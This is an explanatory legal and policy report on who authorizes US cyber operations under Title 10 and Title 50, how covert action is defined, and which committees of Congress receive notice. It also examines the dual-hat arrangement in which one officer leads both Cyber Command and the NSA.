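# Title 10 and Title 50: who authorizes and oversees US cyber operations that use AI

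## When is a secret cyber operation a military operation, and when is it covert action?

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies both carry out secret operations in foreign computer networks. Two titles of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, govern this work. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and officials use its name as shorthand for operations run by the military chain of command. Title 50 covers war and national defense, but its name has become shorthand for intelligence activities and for covert action, which is, roughly, government activity meant to change conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The label on a secret operation determines who must approve it and which committees of Congress hear about it. The label does not depend on the tools used, so the same definitions apply whether or not an operation uses AI.

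DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a Congressional Research Service overview, noted that people who speak of "Title 10 authorities" may mean a chain of command, a source of money, a set of oversight committees or a legal permission to act. Title 50 also gives powers to the Secretary of Defense, who controls several intelligence agencies. An operation can therefore involve both titles, and much of the debate is about the consequences of this overlap.

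### The agencies and their work inside a network

Three organizations matter most here. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 as a civilian body that gathers and analyzes intelligence. It also gave the agency a vaguely worded duty to perform other functions related to intelligence, which presidents since Harry Truman have relied on to order covert action. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence from communications and computer networks. It is part of the Department of Defense but employs many civilians and counts as an intelligence agency. US Cyber Command, which the department set up in 2009, is a military command for fighting in and defending networks. It is not an intelligence agency, although the same officer leads both it and the NSA.

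Operators inside a foreign network may copy data and leave the system running as before, which military doctrine has called exploitation. They may instead cause an effect, for instance by deleting files or shutting a machine down, which doctrine has called attack. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, explained that the two are hard to tell apart because both begin with a break-in and both may leave code behind. A program that records keystrokes alters the target's software even though it only gathers information. Wall, a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, proposed asking whether the intruder takes control of the system or degrades its main functions. He conceded that the answer depends on the intruder's intent, which the victim cannot see. There may also be little time to make the distinction, since the same government hacker might find a network,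 judge its importance and cripple it within seconds.

### The definition of covert action and its exceptions

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (Title 50, section 3093(e)) defines covert action as activity by the US government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition names no agency, so it can cover operations by soldiers as well as by CIA officers. The president must approve any covert action in a written finding, and the intelligence committees of Congress must receive notice of it.

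Congress then excluded four groups of activities from the definition of covert action. The first is activities whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, operational security and administrative work. The second is traditional diplomatic or military activities and routine support to them. The third is traditional law enforcement, and the fourth is routine support to the open activities of other US agencies abroad. For cyber operations, the exceptions for intelligence collection and traditional military activities are nearly always the ones that matter.

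*Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) traces the history of the phrase "primary purpose". In 1974 Congress required a presidential finding for CIA operations abroad unless the agency intended them "solely" to obtain intelligence. In practice, the executive branch and the oversight committees instead asked what an operation was mainly for, and Congress wrote this looser test into the current definition of covert action in 1991.

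The primary-purpose test works tolerably for human spies but less well for software. Chesney's example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant and that no state had acknowledged when he wrote. He observed that, with small changes, such a worm could have continuously sent back data about the plant while letting its owner wreck the machinery on command. A lawyer who must classify the worm before anyone uses it has to pick a primary purpose, but the worm may have two of equal weight, or none.

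"Traditional military activities" is even harder to interpret, because the statute doesn't define the phrase. Members of Congress argued over its meaning in the committee reports that accompanied the bill. In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee proposed a narrow reading, under which a military operation might qualify if nobody noticed it, but never if the government intended to leave it permanently unacknowledged. Chesney pointed out that this reading would have made the exception redundant, since an operation the government is willing to acknowledge is not covert action. The Pentagon objected that the bill could cover deception, psychological operations and advance work for military contingencies. President George H. W. Bush vetoed that bill, mainly for other reasons.

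The 1991 compromise was broader. A hidden operation counted as a traditional military activity if military personnel carried it out under a military commander and it related to hostilities that were under way or "anticipated". The American role in the overall operation also had to be apparent, or the government had to intend to acknowledge it. The military could therefore hide one step, such as the sabotage of a radar station, as long as the campaign it belonged to was open.

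"Anticipated" could be read broadly. Hostilities counted as anticipated if the president or the Secretary of Defense had approved both the hidden activity and operational planning for hostilities. Chesney noted that the armed forces routinely plan for wars that may never happen, so a great deal of activity could qualify. In 2009, the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was applying the label "operational preparation of the environment" to clandestine work with only the "slightest nexus" to some distant, theoretical operation. There was also little to prevent a broad reading, because committee reports help to show what Congress meant but, as Wall stressed, do not have the force of law.

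### Operations meant to go undetected and operations meant to be denied

These arguments rest on an older distinction between clandestine and covert operations. In military usage, a clandestine operation is one that a unit tries to keep unnoticed, though its government is prepared to acknowledge it if the unit is caught. A covert operation hides who sponsored it. For example, everyone may see that a factory has burned down, but the government behind the fire intends to deny its part.

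A secret operation meets the definition of covert action only if the government intends to deny its role. Lawfare's *New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA?*, a legal commentary on a 2018 Senate bill, states that an operation cannot be covert action if the government hopes to avoid detection but would not deny its role afterwards. The exceptions to the definition therefore matter only when the government intends to deny its role.

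Wall went further, arguing that the classification depends on whether the government intends, when the operation begins, to acknowledge the American role later, and that Congress set no deadline for doing so. On his reading, a plan to acknowledge it two years later would be enough, and if nobody ever asks, the government need never speak. This is a defensible reading of the wording, but it means the classification can rest on an intention that nobody outside the executive branch can check.

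The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden shows how the rules apply outside cyberspace. Navy commandos carried it out, but Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, called it a "Title 50" operation because the president had placed it under Panetta's direction. According to Wall, it fell under Title 50 because the government had not at first intended to acknowledge it, and because a mission under CIA control could not be a traditional military activity. The government announced the raid soon afterwards, but that did not change its legal status.

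### What Congress changed in 2018

Cyber operations did not fit this scheme well. The Pentagon often wanted to act against computers far from any battlefield, without being identified and when no open campaign was under way. Chesney described how, as early as 2005, US commanders in the Middle East tried to shut down four jihadist websites. The servers were in Western Europe and Southeast Asia, and it was unclear whether acting against them counted as part of the hostilities in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2010 the CIA and the military openly disagreed over which of them should carry out such attacks. In a draft opinion, Justice Department lawyers avoided deciding whether network attacks outside war zones were covert.

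The congressional negotiators whom DeVine quoted said that, outside areas of active hostilities, this "perceived ambiguity" had limited the Defense Department to proposing cyber actions that it could conduct overtly.

In August 2018, Congress rewrote section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The 2015 version had only directed the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations in response to malicious activity by foreign powers and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them. In the new subsection (b), Congress affirmed that such operations may take place short of hostilities and in places where no hostilities are occurring. Under subsection (c), which decides the question, anyone applying the covert action statute must treat a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity.

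Everything then turns on what "clandestine" means, and section 394(f) sets the conditions:

- The activity must be a military one in cyberspace, or a preparatory action associated with it.
- The president or the Secretary of Defense must have authorized it.
- It must be secret, with the intent that the activity or operation "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It must also fit at least one of three descriptions. It may be part of a military operation plan that the president or the secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by" either of them. It may serve to deter or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States or at Defense Department systems and other assets. Or it may support "information related capabilities", a category in which the Senate's draft had placed military deception and psychological operations.

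The third condition uses the same words about not being "apparent or acknowledged" that Congress used to define covert action. But the covert action statute applies them to the role of the US government, while section 394(f) applies them to "the activity or operation". A strict reader could therefore argue that section 394(f) covers only operations meant to go unnoticed.

That reading is hard to defend. Operations that the government would admit to if caught were never covert action, so they needed no exception, and subsection (c) would achieve almost nothing if it applied only to them. Lawfare read the same phrase in the Senate draft as plainly covering deniable operations, and took that to be the main point of the provision. It supported that aim but objected to the word "clandestine", which already had a settled military meaning, and recommended the neutral term "covered operations" to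 avoid confusion. Congress kept "clandestine". From here on, "clandestine military cyber operation" means one that meets the conditions of section 394(f).

The last condition does not require every operation to belong to a larger military plan. The Senate draft did, as Lawfare summarized it, but in the enacted text a plan is only one of the alternatives. The words "or as directed by the President or the Secretary" allow two readings. They may describe another way a plan can come about, or they may admit any operation that one of the two officials orders. On the second reading, the condition hardly limits anything, because one of them must authorize the operation anyway.

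Under section 394(e), the section neither authorizes any specific operation nor limits any authority the secretary already had. The legal basis for an operation must come from somewhere else, such as the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief or a statute permitting the use of force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to report to Congress when troops enter hostilities, still applies, as does the 2001 authorization to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The separate duty to report sensitive military cyber operations to Congress also remains in place.

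Congress has since added further permissions based on section 394. In 2022 it allowed the president to authorize Cyber Command to operate in foreign cyberspace under the section if a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks against the US government or critical infrastructure. A year later it allowed the Secretary of Defense to conduct cyber operations, in accordance with the same section, against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border. This second measure targets criminal groups, whereas competition between states prompted the 2018 law.

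### How much of the older debate the law settled

Wall and Chesney both wrote before any of this, and they disagreed about what was wrong. Wall thought the law was sound and that Congress had misunderstood it. The two titles, he wrote, are "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive", because the Secretary of Defense holds powers under both. Calling something a Title 10 operation only identifies the source of the mission commander's authority. CIA officers can assist it under their own Title 50 powers, and it remains a Title 10 operation.

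Wall classified operations by who ordered and controlled them. An intelligence activity is one that an intelligence agency performs on tasking from the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. If the Secretary of Defense orders an operation and a military commander controls it, it is a military operation, even if it consists of gathering information. Wall rejected charts that put exploitation under Title 50 and attack under Title 10, since soldiers also collect intelligence to prepare for their own operations. In his view, the fault lay with committees that divided oversight as if military and intelligence work were entirely separate.

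Chesney accepted that military and intelligence work had merged, which he called convergence. By 2012 the CIA was killing people with drones, while special operations troops were running informants and influence campaigns. But he argued that the accountability rules depend on telling intelligence collection, covert action and military activity apart. As the three grow more alike, more high-risk operations can fall under exceptions that require neither a presidential finding nor a report to the intelligence committees. The problem was acute in cyber operations, where the same people might use the same equipment for either the NSA or Cyber Command. Chesney found it strange that such formalities, rather than an operation's risks, should decide whether the president had to approve it.

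For cyberspace, the 2018 law adopted Wall's main position, that military authorization and control decide whether a secret operation is military or covert action. Congress went further than Wall had. In his account of the 1991 compromise, a hidden operation still had to relate to actual or anticipated hostilities and belong to a campaign that the government would acknowledge. Section 394 drops both requirements for operations that defend against malicious cyber activity or support information capabilities, so Chesney's puzzles about where hostilities begin and end matter much less for Cyber Command. Chesney had urged Congress to confirm that the military could conduct network attacks in a defensive capacity, so the law gave him part of what he wanted.

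The law did not resolve his worry about accountability. It made the formal test clearer, but it did not make the operations less risky or address the "primary purpose" problem. Congress deemed these operations traditional military activities only for the purposes of the covert action definition. Chesney argued in 2012 that the military must still report intelligence collection as intelligence collection even when an operation falls outside that definition, and nothing in section 394 changes that argument.

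Three years after the change, West, a Cyber Command lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reached a similarly mixed verdict in *The Rise of the "Fifth Fight" in Cyberspace*. West judged that Congress had meant to end the dispute between agencies and had given the military more freedom of movement, but with "less oversight and public accountability". The military does seem to have gained that freedom. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that the new authorities had turned it from a static force into a very active one.

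### One target, three classifications

Suppose a foreign state uses a logistics network to move troops and fuel. An American team secretly disables the network, shipments stop, and the US government intends never to admit its part.

If the CIA does this, the operation is covert action. It influences military conditions abroad and the American role is hidden, so it meets the definition in section 3093(e). The exception for collecting intelligence does not apply because the operation's primary purpose is to stop the shipments, not to learn about them. The operation is also not a traditional military activity, because no military commander directs it, and section 394 applies only to military operations.

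If Cyber Command does the same thing, the operation again meets the opening words of the definition. But if the Secretary of Defense has authorized it as part of an approved plan for a war with that state, it is a clandestine military cyber operation under section 394(f). Section 394(c) treats such an operation as a traditional military activity, which section 3093(e)(2) excludes from covert action.

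In the third case, the NSA enters the network, copies the shipping records and leaves everything running. The primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, so the exception in section 3093(e)(1) applies and the operation is an intelligence activity, not covert action.

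## Who approves a cyber operation, and when is Congress told?

Before the CIA secretly disables a foreign logistics network, the president must approve the operation in writing, and some members of Congress are normally told. If Cyber Command disables the same network, the Secretary of Defense can approve the operation, and Congress may hear of it two days afterwards or only at a quarterly briefing. The House and Senate intelligence committees are told about covert action, while the defense committees (armed services and appropriations in both chambers) are told about military operations.

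### The presidential finding

Under section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president may authorize a covert action only after determining that it supports "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. This determination is recorded in a presidential finding, which cannot approve an action that has already happened. If an emergency leaves no time to write a finding, someone must record the president's decision as he makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours.

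The finding must name every agency that will pay for the action or play a significant part in it. It must also disclose whether the government plans to use outsiders who are not bound by its rules, such as a foreign intelligence service. It cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute, but this restriction does not mention international law or the law of the target country. The law also bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, which matters for online influence campaigns because posts aimed at foreigners can reach Americans. No agency may spend money on the action until the finding exists.

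The president must report the finding in writing to the intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. The committees cannot veto the finding, but members can object in private. Congress can also deny funds for the activity, and intelligence agencies may not then use other money to pay for it.

The president may also report the finding only to the Gang of Eight if he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make this essential. The group consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. He must give them written reasons for the limit and describe the finding in general terms to the other committee members. Within 180 days, he must either open the finding to all members of both committees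 or give the Gang of Eight a new statement of reasons. He can renew the limit indefinitely, so the full committees may never read the finding.

When a president gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress did not set a deadline in days. President George H. W. Bush, who signed the 1991 law, said he expected to give late notice within a few days, but he reserved the right to claim constitutional authority to wait longer.

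One finding can cover a program that runs for years, so Congress also required notice of any significant change to a covert action and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In deciding what is significant, the president must consider whether the activity:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires wider authorities than the existing ones;
- uses significant money or other resources;
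- requires a separate notice under the rules on intelligence funding;
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods; or
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked.

None of these factors is an automatic trigger, so the White House keeps some discretion in weighing them. The last two will often matter most for network attacks, because an attack can reveal how the Americans got in, and a leak can anger a friendly country whose servers they passed through.

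### Military approval under a classified directive

A clandestine military cyber operation doesn't need a finding. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Donald Trump issued in 2018, largely determines how the president or the Secretary of Defense authorizes one. The text is still classified, so public knowledge of it comes from current and former officials, lawyers and reporters.

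DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* (2025) gives the fullest of these accounts. Officials used to treat offensive cyber operations somewhat like nuclear weapons, with the president approving each use. NSPM-13 replaced the Obama administration's approval policy and delegated authority to the Secretary of Defense. It also included ways to keep agencies from disrupting one another's operations. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, wrote in 2021 that the official who receives the delegation also runs the coordination and approval process, which the White House's National Security Council staff ran under the older approach.

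*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a law firm's 2026 analysis, instead described NSPM-13 as focused on delegating the secretary's own Title 10 powers so that Cyber Command could act quickly. Both descriptions may be right if the president delegated to the secretary and the secretary delegated further. But the public accounts do not show which operations, if any, Cyber Command's commander can approve alone. Section 394(f) still requires authorization by the president or the secretary. A standing order covering a class of operations might satisfy that requirement, though Congress did not address the point.

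Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in April 2025 that NSPM-13 had increased the ability to carry out cyber operations "tenfold". He was describing his own organization's powers and gave no baseline in the quoted testimony. According to DefenseScoop, the military conducted very few cyber operations before 2018, so a tenfold rise could have started from a small number.

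In May 2025 Katherine Sutton, the nominee for the Pentagon's top cyber policy post, told senators it was time to "reevaluate" NSPM-13 and the 2018 change in the law because attacks were getting faster and AI would affect them. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the White House planned to re-examine NSPM-13 and other directives.

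The White House released its cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrored earlier government policy. But General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* (2026) that the strategy "affords additional operational latitude". He did not explain what his command could now do.

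As of early December 2026, the White House had not announced a revised NSPM-13, though it could revise the classified directive without announcing it. In August the president signed a memorandum on cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that is a federal law enforcement program with directors from the Justice and Homeland Security departments.

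### Three kinds of notice to the defense committees

Section 395 of Title 10 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing of any sensitive military cyber operation, promptly and no later than 48 hours after the operation. Offensive and defensive operations can both qualify, but only if the armed forces carry them out and intend a "cyber effect" on a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including that country's armed forces and its proxies elsewhere. An operation does not qualify if the United States is in publicly acknowledged hostilities with the target.

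An operation that fits this description is still not sensitive unless it carries enough risk. At least one of the following must be true:

- The estimate of collateral effects, meaning harm to systems or people other than the target, is medium or high.
- The intelligence gain or loss is medium or high. An attack can cost the United States a source, for instance, if the target finds and closes the route that American spies were using.
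- The probability of political retaliation is medium or high, according to the political-military assessment in the plan for the operation.
- The probability of detection is medium or high although the operators mean to stay hidden.
- The operation is determined to "result in medium or high collateral effects". Congress listed this separately from the estimate, so it may catch an operation that planners rated as low risk but that then went wrong.
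- The secretary considers notice appropriate.

The secretary's discretion replaces only the risk ratings, so an attack on a ransomware gang that is neither a terrorist organization nor a state's proxy falls outside section 395, however dangerous the attack is. The secretary can still inform the committees voluntarily. Training exercises are exempt if every affected country consents. Covert actions are also exempt, so section 395 does not entitle the defense committees to notice of a covert action that the president has reported to the intelligence committees.

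Section 396 of Title 10 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 48 hours after anyone uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. The secretary must also send the committees the combined results of the legal reviews of such capabilities every quarter. Neither requirement covers a tool that the Pentagon does not regard as a weapon, such as one that only opens a way into a network.

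Section 484 also requires quarterly briefings for the defense committees on the military's cyber operations, and section 394(d) specifies that they must include clandestine ones. These briefings cover more than the 48-hour notices do, but they come later, and an operation at the start of a quarter may not come up for over three months.

### The same operation on both timelines

Suppose the United States is not at war with the country that uses the logistics network. The planners expect a medium risk of retaliation, so the military version would count as sensitive. The table assumes that approval comes ten days before the shutdown, though no law sets that interval.

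| Time | CIA covert action | Cyber Command operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before | The president signs a finding. The White House and the agencies that it names know. | The Secretary of Defense approves the plan. Cyber Command knows, as do the agencies with which it coordinates. |
| 9 days before | Both intelligence committees receive the finding. If the president limits access, the Gang of Eight read it and the other members get only a general description. | No committee has to know. |
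| Hour 0 | The network goes down. The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight already know why. | The network goes down. Congress may know nothing about the American role. |
| By hour 48 | The law requires no further notice unless the action has changed significantly. | The defense committees receive a notice under section 395, and another under section 396 if the team used an approved cyber weapon. The intelligence committees receive neither. |
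| Next quarterly briefing | The agencies must have kept the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. | The defense committees hear about the operation among others from that quarter. |
| About day 171 | If only the Gang of Eight has read the finding, the president must open it to both committees or renew his reasons. | No similar review exists. |

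In an emergency, the differences between the two columns can shrink. The president could approve the covert action orally, start it within the hour, put the finding in writing two days later and tell the committees later still, so Congress might receive the military notice first.

In a longer operation, it is unclear when the 48-hour notice period begins. If Cyber Command disrupts the network on and off for six weeks, "following such operation" in section 395 could mean after the first disruption or after the last. Section 396 is clearer because its 48 hours run from the use of the weapon. Section 395 also requires the secretary to give notice "promptly," which is an argument against waiting six weeks, but the Pentagon writes the compliance procedures and initially decides where one operation ends and another begins.

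### Why open war removes the 48-hour notice

Section 395's duty to notify Congress applies when US forces are not in hostilities with the target country, or when they are but the government has not publicly acknowledged it. Once the government acknowledges the hostilities, the duty no longer covers operations against the enemy, presumably because Congress already knows about the war and has other ways to supervise it.

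The United States has been in this position since February 28, 2026, when it and Israel went to war with Iran. Two months later, Rudd told senators that Cyber Command was supporting the regional military command in its campaign against Iran. Johnson reports in *New White House Cyber Strategy Calls for Aggressively Confronting Adversaries* that the White House's March strategy praised the "cyber operators and tools" used in operations against Iran and Venezuela. While US forces are in acknowledged hostilities with Iran, section 395 requires no notice of a cyberattack on an Iranian port or power station, even if planners rate every risk as high.

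The defense committees must still receive notice within 48 hours if the military uses an approved cyber weapon, because section 396 has no exception for hostilities. They must also still receive their quarterly briefing. The president's report under the War Powers Resolution is also due within 48 hours, but it concerns the war as a whole and need not describe individual cyber operations. A CIA covert action against Iran still requires a presidential finding.

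The limits of the exception are less clear. Because section 395 groups a country with its proxies, open war with Iran arguably also removes the notice requirement for attacks on Iranian-backed militias in other countries. An attack on Iranian data held on a European server may also be exempt, since the section depends on whom the effect is aimed at, not where it happens. A cyberattack launched an hour before the first air strike probably does require notice, because hostilities may not have started and the government has certainly not acknowledged them.

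The meaning of "hostilities" is disputed. The term in Section 395 comes from the War Powers Resolution, which does not define it. The House committee behind the 1973 resolution wanted a term broader than "armed conflict" that could cover a tense confrontation before any shooting. Presidents have preferred narrower readings, partly because the resolution gives them 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized. In 2011 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the US air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities because it involved no American ground troops, little risk of American casualties and little danger of escalation. Many members of Congress rejected this argument.

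If a president declares that hostilities with Iran have ended, in order to stop the 60-day clock, the section 395 duty to notify Congress within 48 hours applies again to every later cyber operation. Members of Congress who insist that hostilities are continuing are in effect arguing that the Pentagon owes them fewer notices. If the United States attacks a country only through computers, there are probably no hostilities under the executive's narrow reading of the term, so the 48-hour duty continues.

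### The objections, and the case for speed

The most obvious objection to the military system is that Congress learns of a sensitive operation too late to influence it. A committee chair who thinks an attack might provoke retaliation can say so before a covert action begins, but under section 395 the chair may learn of a military operation up to two days afterward, when the other country may already have responded.

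Defenders answer that cyber operations must move fast. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that Cyber Command works around the clock, while most civilian officials go home. If an opportunity comes up at night or on a weekend, the command may have to choose between waiting for other agencies and breaking the rules on coordination. The official also said the system can handle one-off operations but hampers sustained campaigns. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, said in 2025 that the government's own rules of engagement were "holding us back" against China.

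These complaints are about approval and coordination inside the executive branch, and a notice sent after an operation doesn't delay it. The need for speed is a reason not to require advance notice every time, but the covert action rules already allow for emergencies. The number of operations may be a better argument. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reported that the number of missions rose 25% in a year. Rudd gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many were attacks or how many were sensitive. Still, a president or a committee could hardly consider thousands of operations one by one.

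Another weakness is that the Pentagon largely decides when it owes a notice. Section 395 applies when an operation "is determined to" carry a medium or high risk, but it doesn't say who determines this. In practice the ratings come out of military planning, and the section's retaliation test refers to the military's own plan. An official who wants to avoid a notice has a reason to rate a doubtful risk as low, though this doesn't show that anyone has done so. The committees can ask about ratings in the quarterly briefings, but by then an operation they weren't notified of would already have happened.

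In *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, written for her 2025 confirmation hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee said that notices of sensitive cyber operations "continue to be vague" and held too little information for adequate oversight. It also complained that the Pentagon was often several years late with other cyber reports required by law. Sutton promised to provide sufficient information and said that most of the highest-priority overdue reports should be finished by early summer. The committee's criticism of the notices is stronger evidence of a problem than the structural objections are, because the committee receives the notices and has generally supported giving Cyber Command more freedom.

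Preparatory access may be the largest gap. Long before an attack, operators have to break into the network, map it and leave a way back in. Section 395 may not apply if they intend no effect yet, and unlike section 394, it does not mention preparatory actions. A strict lawyer might argue that planting code is itself a "cyber effect", which section 395 does not define. If the Pentagon disagrees, the defense committees may first hear of the access in a quarterly briefing, or only when someone uses it. The access is itself risky, because a country that finds foreign code in its power grid may take it for preparation for an attack.

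Military lawyers review cyber weapons for legality under international law, an internal check that civilian critics sometimes overlook when they describe Title 10 operations as unsupervised. Corn objects to adding more outside reviewers because they can stall a decision without being accountable for the result. Legal review is narrower than congressional oversight, however. A lawyer can conclude that an attack on a port's computers would be lawful, but whether it is worth the risk of retaliation is a political judgment. Congress receives the results of the legal reviews each quarter, but they are combined and so reveal little about any one decision.

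Tom Wingfield, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy from 2019 to 2021, told DefenseScoop that officials should review cyber authorities more often than those for conventional warfare. He also said they should explore using AI to give leaders a clearer view of operations and to build limits into those operations. This would replace what he called "clunky 20th century techniques for reporting and waiting for permission". Faster reporting could make the notices fuller and easier to produce. But Congress would have to amend section 395 to require notice of preparatory access, or of attacks on a country with which the United States is openly at war.

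## What follows from one general running both Cyber Command and the NSA?

General Joshua Rudd took over both Cyber Command and the NSA on March 20, 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). This arrangement, which officials call the dual-hat, puts one officer in charge of military operations under Title 10 and intelligence collection under Title 50. It also gives him a large say in whether a foreign network that the NSA has entered should stay a source of information or become a target.

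### How the two posts came together

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the command absorbed two military task forces, one defensive and one offensive, and the NSA lent it people, equipment and other resources. General Keith Alexander, who already ran the NSA, led the effort and became the first commander. President Barack Obama later explained in his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016) that this "dual-hat" arrangement, with one officer leading both organizations, let a "fledgling" command draw on the NSA's capabilities and expertise.

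Cyber Command began as part of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. In 2016 Congress required the president to make it a full combatant command, and President Trump gave the order in August 2017. He also asked the Secretary of Defense for a recommendation on the command's future relationship with the NSA.

Section 167b of Title 10, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, gives the head of Cyber Command his powers as commander. He must be a general or admiral confirmed by the Senate, and he directs the command's cyber operations and sets its intelligence requirements. But under subsection (e), the section does not authorize any activity that would require notice to the congressional intelligence committees if the Defense Department carried it out as an intelligence activity. He needs another legal basis for such activities, and he has one as NSA director because the agency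 collects intelligence under Title 50 and presidential orders.

Section 167b neither requires Cyber Command's commander to run the NSA nor limits the command to Title 10 work. Chesney told C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, that existing law would let the president assign the command a Title 50 operation.

The two organizations share a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, and some resources. CyberScoop's *Command and control* reported in 2018 that their work calls for nearly identical tools and skills, both in short supply. Congress has pushed Cyber Command to build more of its own systems. In 2022 it also ordered a review of how far the two bodies' capabilities should be "joint, mutually available, integrated, or interoperable", so it had not assumed that those capabilities would become separate.

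### When listening and attacking need the same way in

Suppose the NSA has spent two years inside a foreign logistics network, copying records that show where troops and fuel are going. Cyber Command now wants to stop the shipments, and the quickest way is to use the NSA's access to disable the network. The network's engineers will then look for the cause, and they may find and close the way in, which would cut off the NSA's supply of records.

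Officials call the comparison intelligence gain/loss. To estimate the loss, the decision-maker has to judge how much the records matter, whether satellites or informants could replace them, and how likely the attack is to expose the access. If the NSA got in through a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer may repair it everywhere after exposure, and the agency could lose sources in other countries. The gain depends most on timing. A three-day delay in shipments is worth little in peacetime but could be decisive on the first day of an invasion.

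Besides attacking now or refusing, Cyber Command could look for a separate route or wait until the records are less useful. A separate route is slower and still risky, because defenders who discover one intruder may search harder and find the other. Jason Kichen, a former intelligence officer, told CyberScoop that the military's efforts to gain its own access can endanger spies who are already inside.

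Because Rudd leads both organizations, he can compare the NSA staff's estimate of the loss from an attack with the Cyber Command staff's estimate of the gain on the same day. The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorize the attack itself, but Rudd can send the secretary a single recommendation that takes both interests into account.

If Cyber Command and the NSA had separate leaders, the commander would have to ask the NSA director for the access, and the director could object. The Secretary of Defense could then settle the dispute, because both organizations belong to his department. If the Director of National Intelligence also objected, the dispute might go to the White House. Jamil Jaffer, a former senior counsel to the House intelligence committee, told CyberScoop that a split would bring many more debates over individual operations to the National Security Council, which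 he compared to "fighting a war by committee".

Jaffer's warning has some force, but the secretary could prevent much of what Jaffer warns about by ruling quickly. Even a general who runs both organizations can't settle objections from an ally or the CIA on his own. When Cyber Command hacked a server in Germany that hosted Islamic State propaganda, the operation angered the German government even though the Pentagon had reportedly notified it.

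The defense and intelligence committees in Congress may each see only half of the trade. A serious intelligence loss can trigger a 48-hour notice, but that notice goes only to the defense committees, even though the intelligence committees oversee the source the NSA lost. The NSA must tell the intelligence committees about significant failures, but its lawyers could argue that deliberately giving up a source is not a failure.

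### The argument over splitting the posts

The most authoritative support for one leader comes from a 2022 review sponsored by the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led it. General Timothy Haugh, who later held both posts, said the review found that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". He said senior officials then decided to keep one leader for both organizations. Haugh gave the review's conclusion without its evidence, and he was defending his own job. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could commission a study independent of the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office.

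Supporters can also point to the speed of modern attacks. Paul Nakasone, who held both posts from 2018 to 2024, said in October 2026 that intruders once took hours to move from their first foothold into the rest of a network. He cited figures that put the average at 29 minutes by 2025 (Otto, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*, 2026). Two agencies that need hours to agree would be too slow to stop such an intruder. This is a better argument for joint defense than for joint control of planned attacks, which operators may prepare for months.

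Obama wanted to separate the two posts in phases, with the NSA continuing to support Cyber Command. In his signing statement, he argued that the command had matured and that each organization needed a leader who could concentrate on its mission. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the government should "discontinue the dual-hat arrangement which I helped design", in testimony reproduced by Strategic Study India (2017). Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, strongly opposed a split at that point, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016). The same article noted that senior officials had worried about giving one person too large a job.

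Deputies can run much of the daily work, which partly answers the worry about workload, but a single vacancy still leaves both organizations without a permanent leader. This happened for almost a year, from the Pentagon's announcement of Haugh's departure on April 4, 2025, until Rudd took over.

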